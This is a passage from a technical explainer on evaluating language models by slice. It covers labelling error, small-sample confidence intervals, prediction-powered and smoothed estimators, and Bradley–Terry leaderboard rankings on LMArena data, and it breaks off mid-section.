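If 80% of the prompts sorted into a slice belong there (p = 0.8), a model that gets 40% right inside the slice and 80% outside appears to score 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48% on the slice. The weakness is still visible but looks smaller than it is.

The prompts labelled as outside the slice have the same problem, because some belong inside it. If a share r of the prompts labelled as outside truly are outside, the measured gap is (p + r − 1) times the true gap. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.95, a true gap of 40 points is measured as 30. An evaluator who checks a few hundred labels by hand can estimate p and r and correct the measured gap. Recall does not appear in the formula for the slice score because, if the missed prompts are like the ones the labeller found, missing them only makes the sample smaller.

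The assumption about errors can easily fail, because a prompt that confuses the labelling model may well confuse the model under test too. In the example, the slice would score 42% if the wrongly included prompts were hard ones, of which the model got only 50% right, and 51% if they were easy ones, of which it got 95% right.

Yang and colleagues' results give a rough check on the formula. In seven of their 26 slices, the models under test did significantly worse than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's imperfect slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm. In five of the seven, accuracy on SemSlicer's slice was closer to the overall figure than accuracy on the true slice, as the formula predicts. For comments about Black people, accuracy was 79% on SemSlicer's slice and 75% on the true slice, against 93.5% overall. For comments about white people, accuracy on SemSlicer's slice was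 further from the overall figure, at 78% compared with 81% on the true slice, but that slice had only about 84 comments, so the three-point difference could be chance.

LMArena has published precision and recall for its own labels. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports what happened when the site replaced its labelling model, Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek V3:

| Category | Precision, old → new (%) | Recall, old → new (%) |
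|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 56.6 → 88.6 | 88.6 → 69.8 |
| Hard prompts | 77.2 → 79.1 | 48.7 → 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 → 83.2 | 89.6 → 89.8 |
| Creative writing | 83.8 → 87.6 | 81.9 → 85.6 |

So p = 0.8 is a realistic value, though the old figure for instruction following is far worse. If a model wins 60% of its votes on prompts that truly test instruction following and 50% on all others, the formula gives it a win rate in the slice of 55.7% with the old labels and 58.9% with the new ones, a rise of three points with no change in the model. On these figures, the new labeller would also put only half as many prompts in the slice as the old one, because that number is proportional to recall divided by precision.

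Accuracy alone can hide such problems. When LMArena launched its creative writing category in 2024, the labeller had 96.1% accuracy, 66.7% precision and 96.6% recall. From these figures, we can infer that only about 7.6% of the test prompts were creative writing, so a labeller that marked every prompt as not creative writing would have been about 92% accurate.

All of LMArena's figures measure agreement with other language models. In the 2025 comparison, a prompt counted as in a category if at least two of four large models put it there. People might sort some prompts differently. For example, one prompt in the data that asks for five catchy brand names combining Lego with writing a résumé is tagged for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, but not for creativity or creative writing.

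## How is performance measured when a slice holds few prompts?

Even with every prompt in the right slice, a score based on only a few of them can be badly wrong by chance. Suppose an evaluator grades a model's answers to 27 randomly chosen prompts from a slice and finds that 19 of them, or 70%, are correct. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a score and the true one, is

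standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/27) ≈ 0.088,

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of graded prompts. A 95% confidence interval is a range built to contain the true score in 95% of samples, and the usual one runs 1.96 standard errors either way. That comes to about 17 points, so the model's true accuracy on the slice could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

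Because n is under a square root, halving this margin takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of 5 points would take about 320. Grading that many in every slice gets expensive. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites $9,337 in fees to run one model through HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Where there is no answer key, a person also has to read every answer.

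Slices that combine several properties of people run short of data, just as slices that combine LMArena's ten tags do. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race in the sample, 8 have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", so nobody finds out how well the system works for them.

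### Getting the interval right

The interval above assumes that a score averaged over many prompts varies from sample to sample along a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

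They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which accounts for how the standard error changes with the true accuracy. For 19 correct answers out of 27 it runs from 52% to 84%, close to the simple interval. For 27 out of 27 it runs from 88% to 100%, which is far more sensible than reporting no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) makes the same recommendation for accuracies and presents a software package that does not report statistics on fewer than 15 prompts.

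All of these intervals assume that the graded items are independent, and conclusions can change when they aren't. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether speech recognition systems made errors on groups such as Black women that the separate effects of race and gender could not explain. Their 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence of such combined effects. When they first averaged over each speaker's recordings, the intervals became much wider and the evidence disappeared. An evaluator with 200 prompts from ten users has the same problem.

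The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. If an evaluator wants the model's score on a fixed set of N prompts, grading all of them leaves no sampling error, and grading only n of them multiplies the squared standard error by (1 − n/N). With 27 graded prompts out of 250, the margin of error falls from 17 points to 16. This reduction does not apply if the score is meant to predict accuracy on future prompts. Kawano and colleagues estimate scores on fixed sets, which is easier than predicting accuracy on future prompts.

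### Adding cheap predictions

The direct estimate is the share of graded prompts that the model answered correctly. If 27 prompts in a slice of 250 are graded, this estimate doesn't use the other 223, although the evaluator can often predict with little effort whether the model answered each of them correctly. The prediction might come from an automated judge, which is a language model that grades answers, or from how often earlier models got the question right.

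Reporting the judge's average alone is risky. Judges have biases, such as scoring longer answers higher, and having them score more prompts doesn't remove these. High agreement with human raters doesn't make the average safe either. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement with human raters was about 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's bias is clear enough to be mistaken for a real difference.

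Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the graded prompts to correct the judge:

PPI estimate = average prediction over all prompts in the slice + average of (grade − prediction) over the graded prompts.

Suppose the judge marks 80% of the 250 answers correct. Of the 27 answers that a human also graded, the judge marks 22 correct and the human marks 19 correct. The judge therefore overestimates accuracy on these answers by 3/27, or 11 points, so the PPI estimate is 80% − 11% = 69%. Equivalently, PPI corrects the direct estimate of 70.4% (19/27). The judge marks 81.5% of the graded answers correct but only 80% of the whole slice, which suggests that the graded sample was slightly easy, so PPI lowers the direct estimate by the 1.5-point difference.

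If the graded prompts are a random sample, this correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, but a bad judge still adds noise. The sampling error depends on how much the gap between grade and prediction varies, instead of how much the grades vary. For a model with 70% accuracy, the variance of the grades is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the judge disagrees with the grader on a share e of the prompts, equally often in each direction, the variance of the gap is e. PPI is therefore more precise than the direct estimate only if the judge disagrees on fewer than 21% of prompts.

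Real judges can fall short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the votes of LMArena users and was right 68% of the time. If the votes split evenly between two models, their variance is 0.25, but with 32% of the predictions wrong, the gap between votes and predictions has a variance of 0.32. PPI would then have a larger sampling error than using the votes alone.

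The remedy is to decide from the data how far to trust the predictions:

tuned estimate = direct estimate + λ × (average prediction over all prompts − average prediction over the graded prompts).

Setting λ to 0 gives the direct estimate, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The best λ is the slope from regressing grades on predictions, and it is close to zero if the predictions are useless. With this λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of the direct estimate, where ρ is the correlation between grades and predictions within the slice. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) derive this result in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. For the GPT-5.2 judge and evenly split votes, ρ would be about 0.37, so the typical error would fall by only 7%.

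Arawjo expresses the benefit as extra human grades. The tuned estimate is as precise as one based on human grades alone for 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) times as many prompts. With ρ² = 0.4, the 27 graded prompts give the same precision as about 42. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. On the assumptions above, the LMArena judge has a ρ² of about 0.13.

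PPI dates from 2023, but Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that its formula for an average is algebraically identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. The tuned form of PPI corresponds to survey statisticians' generalized regression estimator (GREG), and Kawano and colleagues use that name.

With few graded prompts, the correction is noisy, and pooling corrections from several slices introduces errors if the judge's bias varies between them. If a judge scores code 10 points too high and poetry accurately, a shared correction of 5 points leaves code 5 points too high and poetry 5 points too low. Emmenegger and colleagues use grades from other slices to learn how judge scores translate into human grades, then correct the translated scores with the target slice's own grades. They prove that in large samples a straight-line translation does not improve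 on the tuned estimate, so the extra step helps only if the relationship is curved.

### Borrowing from other slices

Smoothing uses the other slices more fully. If a model scores around 70% on most kinds of reasoning question, a score of 50% on a kind with few graded prompts is probably partly bad luck. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by Robert Fay and Roger Herriot on incomes in small places. According to *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021), a US government programme uses it to estimate poverty in each county.

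The Fay–Herriot model makes two assumptions about each slice:

- The direct estimate z equals the true score plus a sampling error with variance d.
- The true score equals a predicted value m plus a deviation particular to the slice. These deviations have variance σ² across slices.

The predicted value comes from a regression fitted to all the slices at once. It might be the overall average, or it might depend on something known about each slice, such as the judge's average score there. The evaluator estimates σ² from how much the direct estimates scatter around the predicted values beyond what sampling error would produce. The smoothed estimate is then

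smoothed estimate = γ·z + (1 − γ)·m, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d).

So γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the slice's own data count in the result. Take a slice where a model gets about half the graded prompts right and the regression predicts 0.70. Let σ² be 0.01, which means that true scores typically lie about 10 points from their predicted values. With 27 graded prompts, d is 0.5 × 0.5/27 ≈ 0.0093, so γ is 0.01/0.0193 ≈ 0.52, and the smoothed estimate is 0.52 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60. The pull towards the predicted value fades as the number of graded prompts grows:

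| Graded prompts, half answered correctly | d | γ | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 27 | 0.0093 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 270 | 0.00093 | 0.92 | 52% |

If the assumptions hold and the evaluator knows σ² and m, smoothing also multiplies the standard error by √γ. With 27 prompts, the 95% margin of error falls from 19 points to 14.

Three papers from 2024 brought this kind of smoothing into disaggregated evaluation. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that models a group's score as a constant plus adjustments for age, race, gender, the exact combination of the three, and explanatory factors such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty on large adjustments shrinks those with little data behind them towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same score. The researchers drew repeated samples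 from 73,988 hospital admissions so that they could check each estimate against the true value. Their method was much more accurate than the direct estimate for groups of 25 or fewer, and its intervals were up to 20% narrower while still containing the true value about as often as they should.

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) use a similar additive structure in *SureMap*, but choose the amount of smoothing with a formula that estimates an estimator's error without knowing the true values. SureMap can also use data from other organisations that evaluate the same model, and they only have to share group averages and counts. In one test, an income classifier trained on Californian data was evaluated in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's error was roughly half that of the direct estimates in a typical state, but higher than theirs in two.

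The third paper, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024), used smoothing to estimate the accuracy of four small language models by topic on benchmarks such as MMLU. Smoothing lowered the average squared error by about 30% compared with direct estimates. It helped less where slices were already large, and on the text-generation tasks in the BIG-bench benchmark it raised the squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

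### A test with 34 task types

Kawano and colleagues combine the two approaches by using GREG estimates instead of direct estimates in the Fay–Herriot model. They tested the combination on Microsoft's phi-4, using public data on the answers of about 4,400 language models to the same 9,324 questions. The questions came from five benchmarks and fell into 34 task types, which served as slices.

Since phi-4's answers to all the questions were already known, the researchers could compare every estimate with the truth. They drew a random 10% of each slice, 932 questions in total or about 27 per slice, and estimated all 34 accuracies from these. They repeated this 100 times, with three sources of predictions:

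- the answers of an earlier model specialised in mathematics (correlation of 0.31 with phi-4's results)
- the answers of a small general-purpose model (0.33)
- the share of about 2,200 earlier models that got each question right (0.61)

The table gives the typical error, measured as the root mean squared error in percentage points:

| Estimator | Maths model | General model | Share of earlier models |
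|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| PPI | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| GREG | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot on direct estimates | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| The same, also grouping slices by benchmark | 7.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Fay–Herriot on GREG estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also grouping slices by benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With either of the weak predictors, PPI was worse than using no predictions. GREG avoided this by cutting λ to about a third, but gained almost nothing. The best combination lowered the error from 8.2 points to 5.9. An evaluator using direct estimates would have had to grade twice as many questions to do better, with an error of about 5.5 points.

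Very little of this improvement came from smoothing alone. When Kawano and colleagues pulled the direct estimates towards a common average without using any predictions, the error fell by less than 0.2 points. Predicting which task types were likely to be hard helped much more, presumably because Phi-4's accuracy varied so much between types that the common average was a poor guide to any one of them.

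The two weak predictors show that predicting which task types a model will find hard is separate from predicting its results on individual questions. Both correlated about equally with phi-4's results question by question, but the general model's average scores were a better guide to which task types phi-4 would find hard. The maths model's averages were misleading because it did well on mathematics and badly on a benchmark of instruction following. Grouping the slices by benchmark, which lets task types from the same benchmark share part of their deviation, made up for most of this problem.

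The best result depends on having thousands of earlier models' answers to the same questions. That is realistic for a public benchmark, but a company with a new private test set would have to use weaker predictions, which gave a gain of about one point.

### A test on user ratings

The second study used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated each response from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated its 68,371 ratings as the traffic of a single chatbot service. They divided the ratings by model and by three types of conversation, which gave 63 slices. A 10% sample had about 108 ratings per slice.

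The judge was GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which predicted every rating for about six dollars in total. Its predictions correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the slice averages. Some estimates also used each response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant had chosen it over the alternatives on screen.

| Estimator | Typical error (points) | Average width of 95% interval in one sample |
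|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| GREG, judge only | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GREG, judge and response facts | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Smoothed GREG, judge only | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Smoothed GREG, judge and response facts | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| The same, also grouping slices by model, judge only | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| The same, also grouping slices by model, judge and response facts | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Smoothing helped most where the direct estimates were least precise. In the quarter of slices with the least precise direct estimates, the average interval was 15 points wide for the direct estimate and 7 points wide for the best smoothed estimate. These slices also had the lowest satisfaction, so a company monitoring its service would particularly want to know about them.

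The strongest result probably overstates how well the method would work for most chatbots, though. Participants rated the responses they chose 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, so their choices contain much of the information in the ratings. Most chatbots show one answer at a time and have no record of such choices. With the judge alone, the best estimate had an error of 1.9 points, still about a fifth lower than the direct estimate's.

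### When the graded prompts are not a random sample

Everything so far assumes that the graded prompts were sampled at random. In a deployed system, a human reviewer often sees a conversation because a user complained or a filter flagged it. Kawano and colleagues simulated this by sampling PRISM responses so that rejected ones were about twice as likely to be included as chosen ones. They then calculated the slice averages as if the sample had been random.

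The estimates were too low, and drawing more ratings didn't help. A rough calculation shows why. If 40% of all responses are chosen ones, the true average rating is 0.4 × 81.7 + 0.6 × 54.1 ≈ 65.1. In the distorted sample, the chosen share drops to about 26% and the average to about 61.4. Going from a thousand ratings to ten thousand leaves this 3.7-point error unchanged but narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. In the experiment, the intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

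PPI doesn't solve this, because the graded prompts it uses to correct the judge are unrepresentative. The GPT-5 nano judge scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, so its scores did not reflect most of the difference that distorted the sample.

Unequal sampling is harmless if the evaluator knows each prompt's chance of being sampled. For example, an evaluator who grades rare prompts at ten times the usual rate can count each of them a tenth as much when averaging. But nobody knows how likely a given conversation is to draw a complaint or a flag, and the evaluator can't work this out from the graded answers alone. Flagged conversations are useful for finding problems, but measuring how common those problems are requires at least a modest random sample.

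### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

Grouping slices improved the PRISM estimates when the judge was the only predictor and made them worse when the response facts were available. An evaluator can't know this in advance, and outside an experiment there are no true scores to check against. Kawano and colleagues therefore propose a way to compare estimators using only the graded sample:

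1. Split the graded prompts in each slice at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside and compute each candidate estimate from the other four.
3. Square the difference between that estimate and the direct estimate from the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for every part, average the results, and subtract the amount that comes from sampling error in the direct estimates.

The last step matters because a fifth of the sample gives a very noisy reference for comparison. The direct estimate had a typical error of 2.5 points on the full PRISM sample, so its error on a fifth of the sample is about √5 × 2.5 ≈ 5.6 points. A candidate whose true error is 1.5 points would then appear to have an error of √(5.6² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.8 points, nearly four times the true value.

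The experimental results match this arithmetic. Without the subtraction, the procedure overstated the chosen estimator's error fourfold on average, and with it the reported error was only 7% too high. The uncorrected version chose equally good estimators, because the noise inflated every candidate's score. The benefit of the correction is that evaluators know roughly how far to trust the final numbers when deciding whether to pay for more grading.

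### Can smoothing hide an exceptional slice?

The main objection to smoothing is that it makes every slice look more typical, when people disaggregate in order to find unusual slices. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own method biases estimates towards smaller disparities and could make a system look fairer than it is. For example, if two groups have true accuracies of 60% and 80%, and both have a predicted value of 70% and a γ of 0.52, their smoothed scores will on average be about 65% and 75%, which is half the true gap.

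In the speech recognition data, the systems made the most errors on Black men and the fewest on white women. Herlihy and colleagues found that smoothing moved the estimates for both groups towards the average. The estimates moved further when the researchers counted speakers instead of recordings, because the groups were then smaller.

The Fay–Herriot formula shows which slices lose out. If a slice's true score lies a distance δ from its predicted value, the smoothed estimate has an expected squared error of γ²d + (1 − γ)²δ², compared with d for the direct estimate. Substituting for γ and rearranging, smoothing gives the smaller error only when

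δ² < 2σ² + d.

With σ² = 0.01 and d = 0.0093, smoothing helps any slice within 17 points of its predicted value and harms the rest. If the deviations follow a bell curve, about 9% of slices fall outside that range, or three in a set of 34.

Smoothing seriously harms the estimate for a slice whose true accuracy is very far from the regression's prediction. Suppose a model's true accuracy on some kind of prompt is 30%, the regression predicts 70%, and the evaluator grades 27 prompts. The direct estimate will average 30%, with a margin of about 17 points. The smoothed estimate will average about 48%, with a margin of 13 points, so its interval will contain the true accuracy in only about 18% of samples.

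The good coverage figures in the literature are averages over slices, so an individual slice can still have poor coverage. If the intervals for 33 slices contain the truth 97% of the time and those for one other slice do so 18% of the time, the average is still about 95%. Fogliato and colleagues and Kawano and colleagues both report this average.

The phi-4 study also left out some of the most extreme cases. Kawano and colleagues excluded one task type because phi-4 had answered every question in it correctly. In each repetition, they also dropped any slice whose graded answers were all right or all wrong, because its estimated variance was then zero. They dropped fewer than one slice per repetition on average, but a model is likely to be exceptional on such slices. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on a slice would answer 27 questions in a row correctly about a quarter of the time. *Areal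 Disaggregation* (2026), a paper on regional statistics, describes the underlying weakness of Fay–Herriot models, which need stable direct estimates and variances that very sparse data may not provide.

Direct estimates, by contrast, can show differences between slices that don't exist. If a model has a true accuracy of 70% on all 34 slices and an evaluator grades 27 prompts in each, the lowest direct estimate will typically be around 52% and the highest around 88%. Someone who reads those scores without their intervals will see a serious weakness and a notable strength, though the model has neither. Smoothing would correctly pull the scores back towards 70%.

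Whether a result is exceptional also depends on the predicted value. If the regression includes earlier models' results, it will predict low scores on a task type that is hard for every model, so smoothing will not hide the difficulty. Smoothing can hide a result when one model does unusually well or badly on a slice for reasons that the predictors don't capture. MiniMax's minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall on LMArena but first in mathematics. Smoothing would have preserved most of its lead in mathematics because it had 168 decided votes there, enough for γ to be about 0.92 if σ² is 0.01. With only 13 votes, it would have lost more than half of that lead.

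An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing the direct estimate and its interval next to the smoothed one. For the example model with 30% accuracy, the direct interval runs from about 13% to 47%, far enough below the predicted 70% to give a clear reason to look closer. Grading another 100 prompts from that slice would raise γ to about 0.86 and lower the smoothed estimate from 48% to about 36%. This takes much less work than grading another 100 prompts in every slice. If missing a failure would be dangerous, as with medical advice, it makes sense to follow up on direct estimates that look bad, even though many will be false alarms.

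## How are models ranked within a slice, and when can the ranking be trusted?

When the data are votes between pairs of answers, researchers usually rank the models within a slice. LMArena and most researchers who use its data compute the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which corrects for differences in the strength of the opponents each model faced. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a general method for paired comparisons.

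### From votes to strengths

Bradley–Terry gives each language model i a single strength, θ_i. The probability that a voter prefers model i to model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% probability of winning. A lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger model's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Conversely, the difference in strength between two models is the natural logarithm of the ratio of one model's wins to its losses against the other.

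Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 votes against B, B wins 80 of its 100 votes against C, and A is never compared with C. B has won 120 of its 200 votes, so A and B have the same raw win rate of 60%. Bradley–Terry scores A above B by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 and B above C by ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39. A ranks first because B got most of its wins against a weak opponent. These score gaps also imply that A would beat C 86% of the time.

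If A and C had also been compared, a single set of strengths would rarely match all three win rates exactly. The software then picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With those strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

Adding the same amount to every model's strength changes none of the predictions, so a leaderboard has to anchor its scale somewhere. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that LMArena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and counted a tie as half a win for each side. LMArena's points are scaled like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of decided votes.

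A single score per model cannot represent cycles, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rankings can also be unreliable when some models have far fewer comparisons than others. The University of Michigan (2025) reported a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers differed. Strengths estimated from few votes are noisy, so if a list contains many models with few votes, one of them will probably rank near the top by luck. LMArena has since changed its ranking code to reweight models with fewer votes.

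### Fitting each slice separately

The simplest way to rank models within a slice is to run Bradley–Terry on only that slice's votes. This makes no assumptions about how slices relate to each other, but it needs a lot of votes in each slice.

In the example above, the standard error of A's lead over B is √(1/60 + 1/40) ≈ 0.20, so the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from just above 0 to about 0.8. After 100 votes split 60–40, A might be barely better than B, or it might win 69% of the time. Distinguishing two models that are 25 points apart takes about 740 head-to-head votes, although results against shared opponents also help.

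Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes per slice. Only 0.6% of LMArena's prompts ask for help with SQL, a language for querying databases, so a separate SQL ranking would take around a million votes in total. The 53 mid-level topics that Jung and colleagues used averaged about 2,560 votes each, including ties, which is below that range.

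### From strengths to ranks

An evaluator who has strengths and standard errors still has to work out how uncertain the ranks are. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, by Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, does this through the differences between models, since a model's rank depends only on which rivals are stronger. For a given model, the procedure is:

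1. Estimate the difference in strength between the model and each rival, with its standard error.
2. Put an interval around each difference. The multiplier has to be larger than the usual 1.96, and a simulation sets it so that all the intervals are correct at once in 95% of samples.
3. Count the rivals whose interval lies entirely on one side of zero. These are clearly stronger or clearly weaker, and the data leave the order of the others open.

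With M models in total, the rank confidence set runs from

1 + (number of clearly stronger rivals) to M − (number of clearly weaker rivals).

If two of a model's nine rivals are clearly stronger and three are clearly weaker, its set of plausible ranks is [3,7]. This set is valid only for that model's rank. Claims about all ten ranks together require intervals that hold for all 45 pairs at once, which makes the sets wider.

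LMArena publishes a similar measure, the rank spread, but builds it from each model's own confidence interval. A rival counts as stronger only if its whole interval lies above the model's. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), readers can add the rank spread to the leaderboard as a column.

The two methods can disagree in either direction. Suppose every strength has the same standard error s and the errors are independent. Two separate 95% intervals stop overlapping when the strengths differ by 2 × 1.96s ≈ 3.9s. An interval for a single difference excludes zero at 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.8s, so the overlap rule misses some real differences when only one pair is compared. Guarding against errors across nine rivals at once requires a difference of about 3.9s, the same as the overlap rule, and 400 rivals require about 5.4s. On a leaderboard as long as LMArena's, the rank spread can therefore be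 too narrow where many models are close together.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They used an LMArena dataset of 57,477 votes. Those votes form about 1.65 billion possible pairs, so trying every combination was impractical. They used calculus to estimate how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to confirm that the top model changed.

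Removing two votes was enough to change the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote changes a model's estimated strength roughly in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. If a model had a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss counts for 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal and 0.05 for the expected win.

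If two votes decide first place, the top two models are effectively tied, and a rank confidence set would already show that neither is clearly first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) counts 64 models in this dataset, which makes about 1,800 votes per model. With that many votes, a model's number of wins would typically vary by about 20 through chance alone.

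Oyarhoseini and colleagues' other results fit this reading. Their own search on the same data had to remove five votes or reverse three to change the top model. Across seven datasets, swapping two models' ranks so that their confidence intervals did not overlap took about 13 times as many changes as swapping the ranks alone. Changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected the ranking.

How easily a ranking's top spot changes probably depends more on how close the top two are than on who votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and well-designed questions make a ranking more stable. They had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the top model on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with expert votes, but MT-bench compared only six models. In a ranking of basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 game results was enough to change the top team, even though game results don't depend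 on voters' judgment.

Removing a few votes is more likely to change the ranking within a slice than the overall ranking. For a given lead, the number of votes that must be removed to reverse it is roughly proportional to the total number of votes. If removing 100 votes would reverse the order of two models on the full data, removing about two would reverse it in a slice with the same lead and a fiftieth of the votes. A few careless or dishonest voters could therefore decide which model ranks first in a slice without much affecting the overall ranking. Deleting surprising votes would not solve this, because it would reinforce the existing order.

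Removing a model can change a ranking more than removing votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the same LMArena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed places, one of them by ten. A slice ranking can therefore change when a site retires an old model, even if the remaining models and their votes stay the same.

### Letting strength depend on labels

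Instead of fitting each slice separately, Avelar Menendez and colleagues use the baseline and label adjustments described earlier:

θ_i(x) = β_0i + x·β_i.

Here x is a list of ones and zeros recording which labels the prompt has, β_0i is model i's baseline (its strength on a prompt with no labels), and β_i contains its adjustment for each label. If a model has a baseline of 0.2 and adjustments of +0.3 for code and −0.1 for mathematics, its strength on a mathematical coding prompt is 0.4. Every vote on a coding prompt helps estimate the code adjustment, whatever other labels the prompt has.

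They applied this to ten models and LMArena's ten tags, leaving out ties. For each tag, they gave each model a rank and a 95% confidence set of ranks, using only prompts with that tag and no other. These 100 sets span nearly seven of the ten possible ranks on average, and only two contain a single rank. Amazon's Nova Pro is last on prompts tagged only for creativity, and xAI's Grok-4 is first on prompts tagged only for specificity (those that ask for a specific output), which is the only tag with a clear winner.

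Much of the width comes from having limited data. If the researchers used only votes comparing two of the ten models, and LMArena had paired all 53 models in the dataset equally often, they would have about 3,200 decided votes to estimate 110 numbers. These ten models are popular, so the actual number of votes is probably higher, but not by enough to determine most of the ranks.

The sets may be too narrow because the researchers split conversations with several turns into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, although the votes in each conversation came from the same person discussing the same subject. Around five of the 100 sets could also miss the true rank by chance, so even Grok-4's first place on specificity needs confirmation with new votes.

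### Do label effects add up?

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also report predictions for prompts with several labels at once, and Grok-4's results show how much depends on the assumption that the adjustments add up:

| Labels on the prompt | Grok-4: rank and set | Qwen-Max: rank and set |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 [3,8] | 1 [1,4] |
| Complexity | 3 [1,8] | 5 [1,9] |
| Domain knowledge | 1 [1,5] | 6 [2,8] |
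| Problem-solving | 9 [6,10] | 2 [1,8] |
| Real-world application | 9 [4,10] | 2 [1,6] |
| Technical accuracy | 6 [1,10] | 3 [1,8] |
| All six of these | 10 [10,10] | 2 [1,3] |
| Specificity | 1 [1,1] | 10 [6,10] |
| A combination of creative labels | 1 [1,1] | 9 [4,10] |

Grok-4 is fifth on code alone and isn't last on any of the six coding labels, yet its predicted rank on all six together is last, with no uncertainty. This can happen because a model's strength on the combination is its baseline plus six adjustments, so small disadvantages add up. Suppose a model leads a rival by 0.3 on prompts with no labels, and each label reduces that lead by 0.2. The model still leads by 0.1 on prompts with any one label, but with all six it trails by 0.9 and would win only 29% of the votes.

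Grok-4 may not be that weak on complex coding tasks, because the six labels describe overlapping qualities. A weakness on complex prompts may be largely the same as a weakness on problem-solving prompts. If the true disadvantage stops growing after two or three labels, the formula will overstate it for prompts with six.

On the other hand, prompts that are hard in several ways at once are probably more common than prompts with only a code tag. If so, there is more data on the combination than on code alone, which would explain why the sets for the combined coding labels are narrower. Fifth place on code alone might then be the less reliable result.

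A direct check would compare Grok-4's predicted and actual win rates on prompts with all six labels. Another would test whether adding a separate adjustment for pairs of labels improves predictions on new votes. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking* reports neither check. The set [10,10] accounts for sampling error but assumes that the formula is correct.

### Rankings for long prompts

The x in the formula can also be a quantity. Using an older LMArena dataset of about 55,000 votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the strengths of five models rise or fall in a straight line with prompt length. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, which are often short words or parts of words. The sets below hold for all five models at once:

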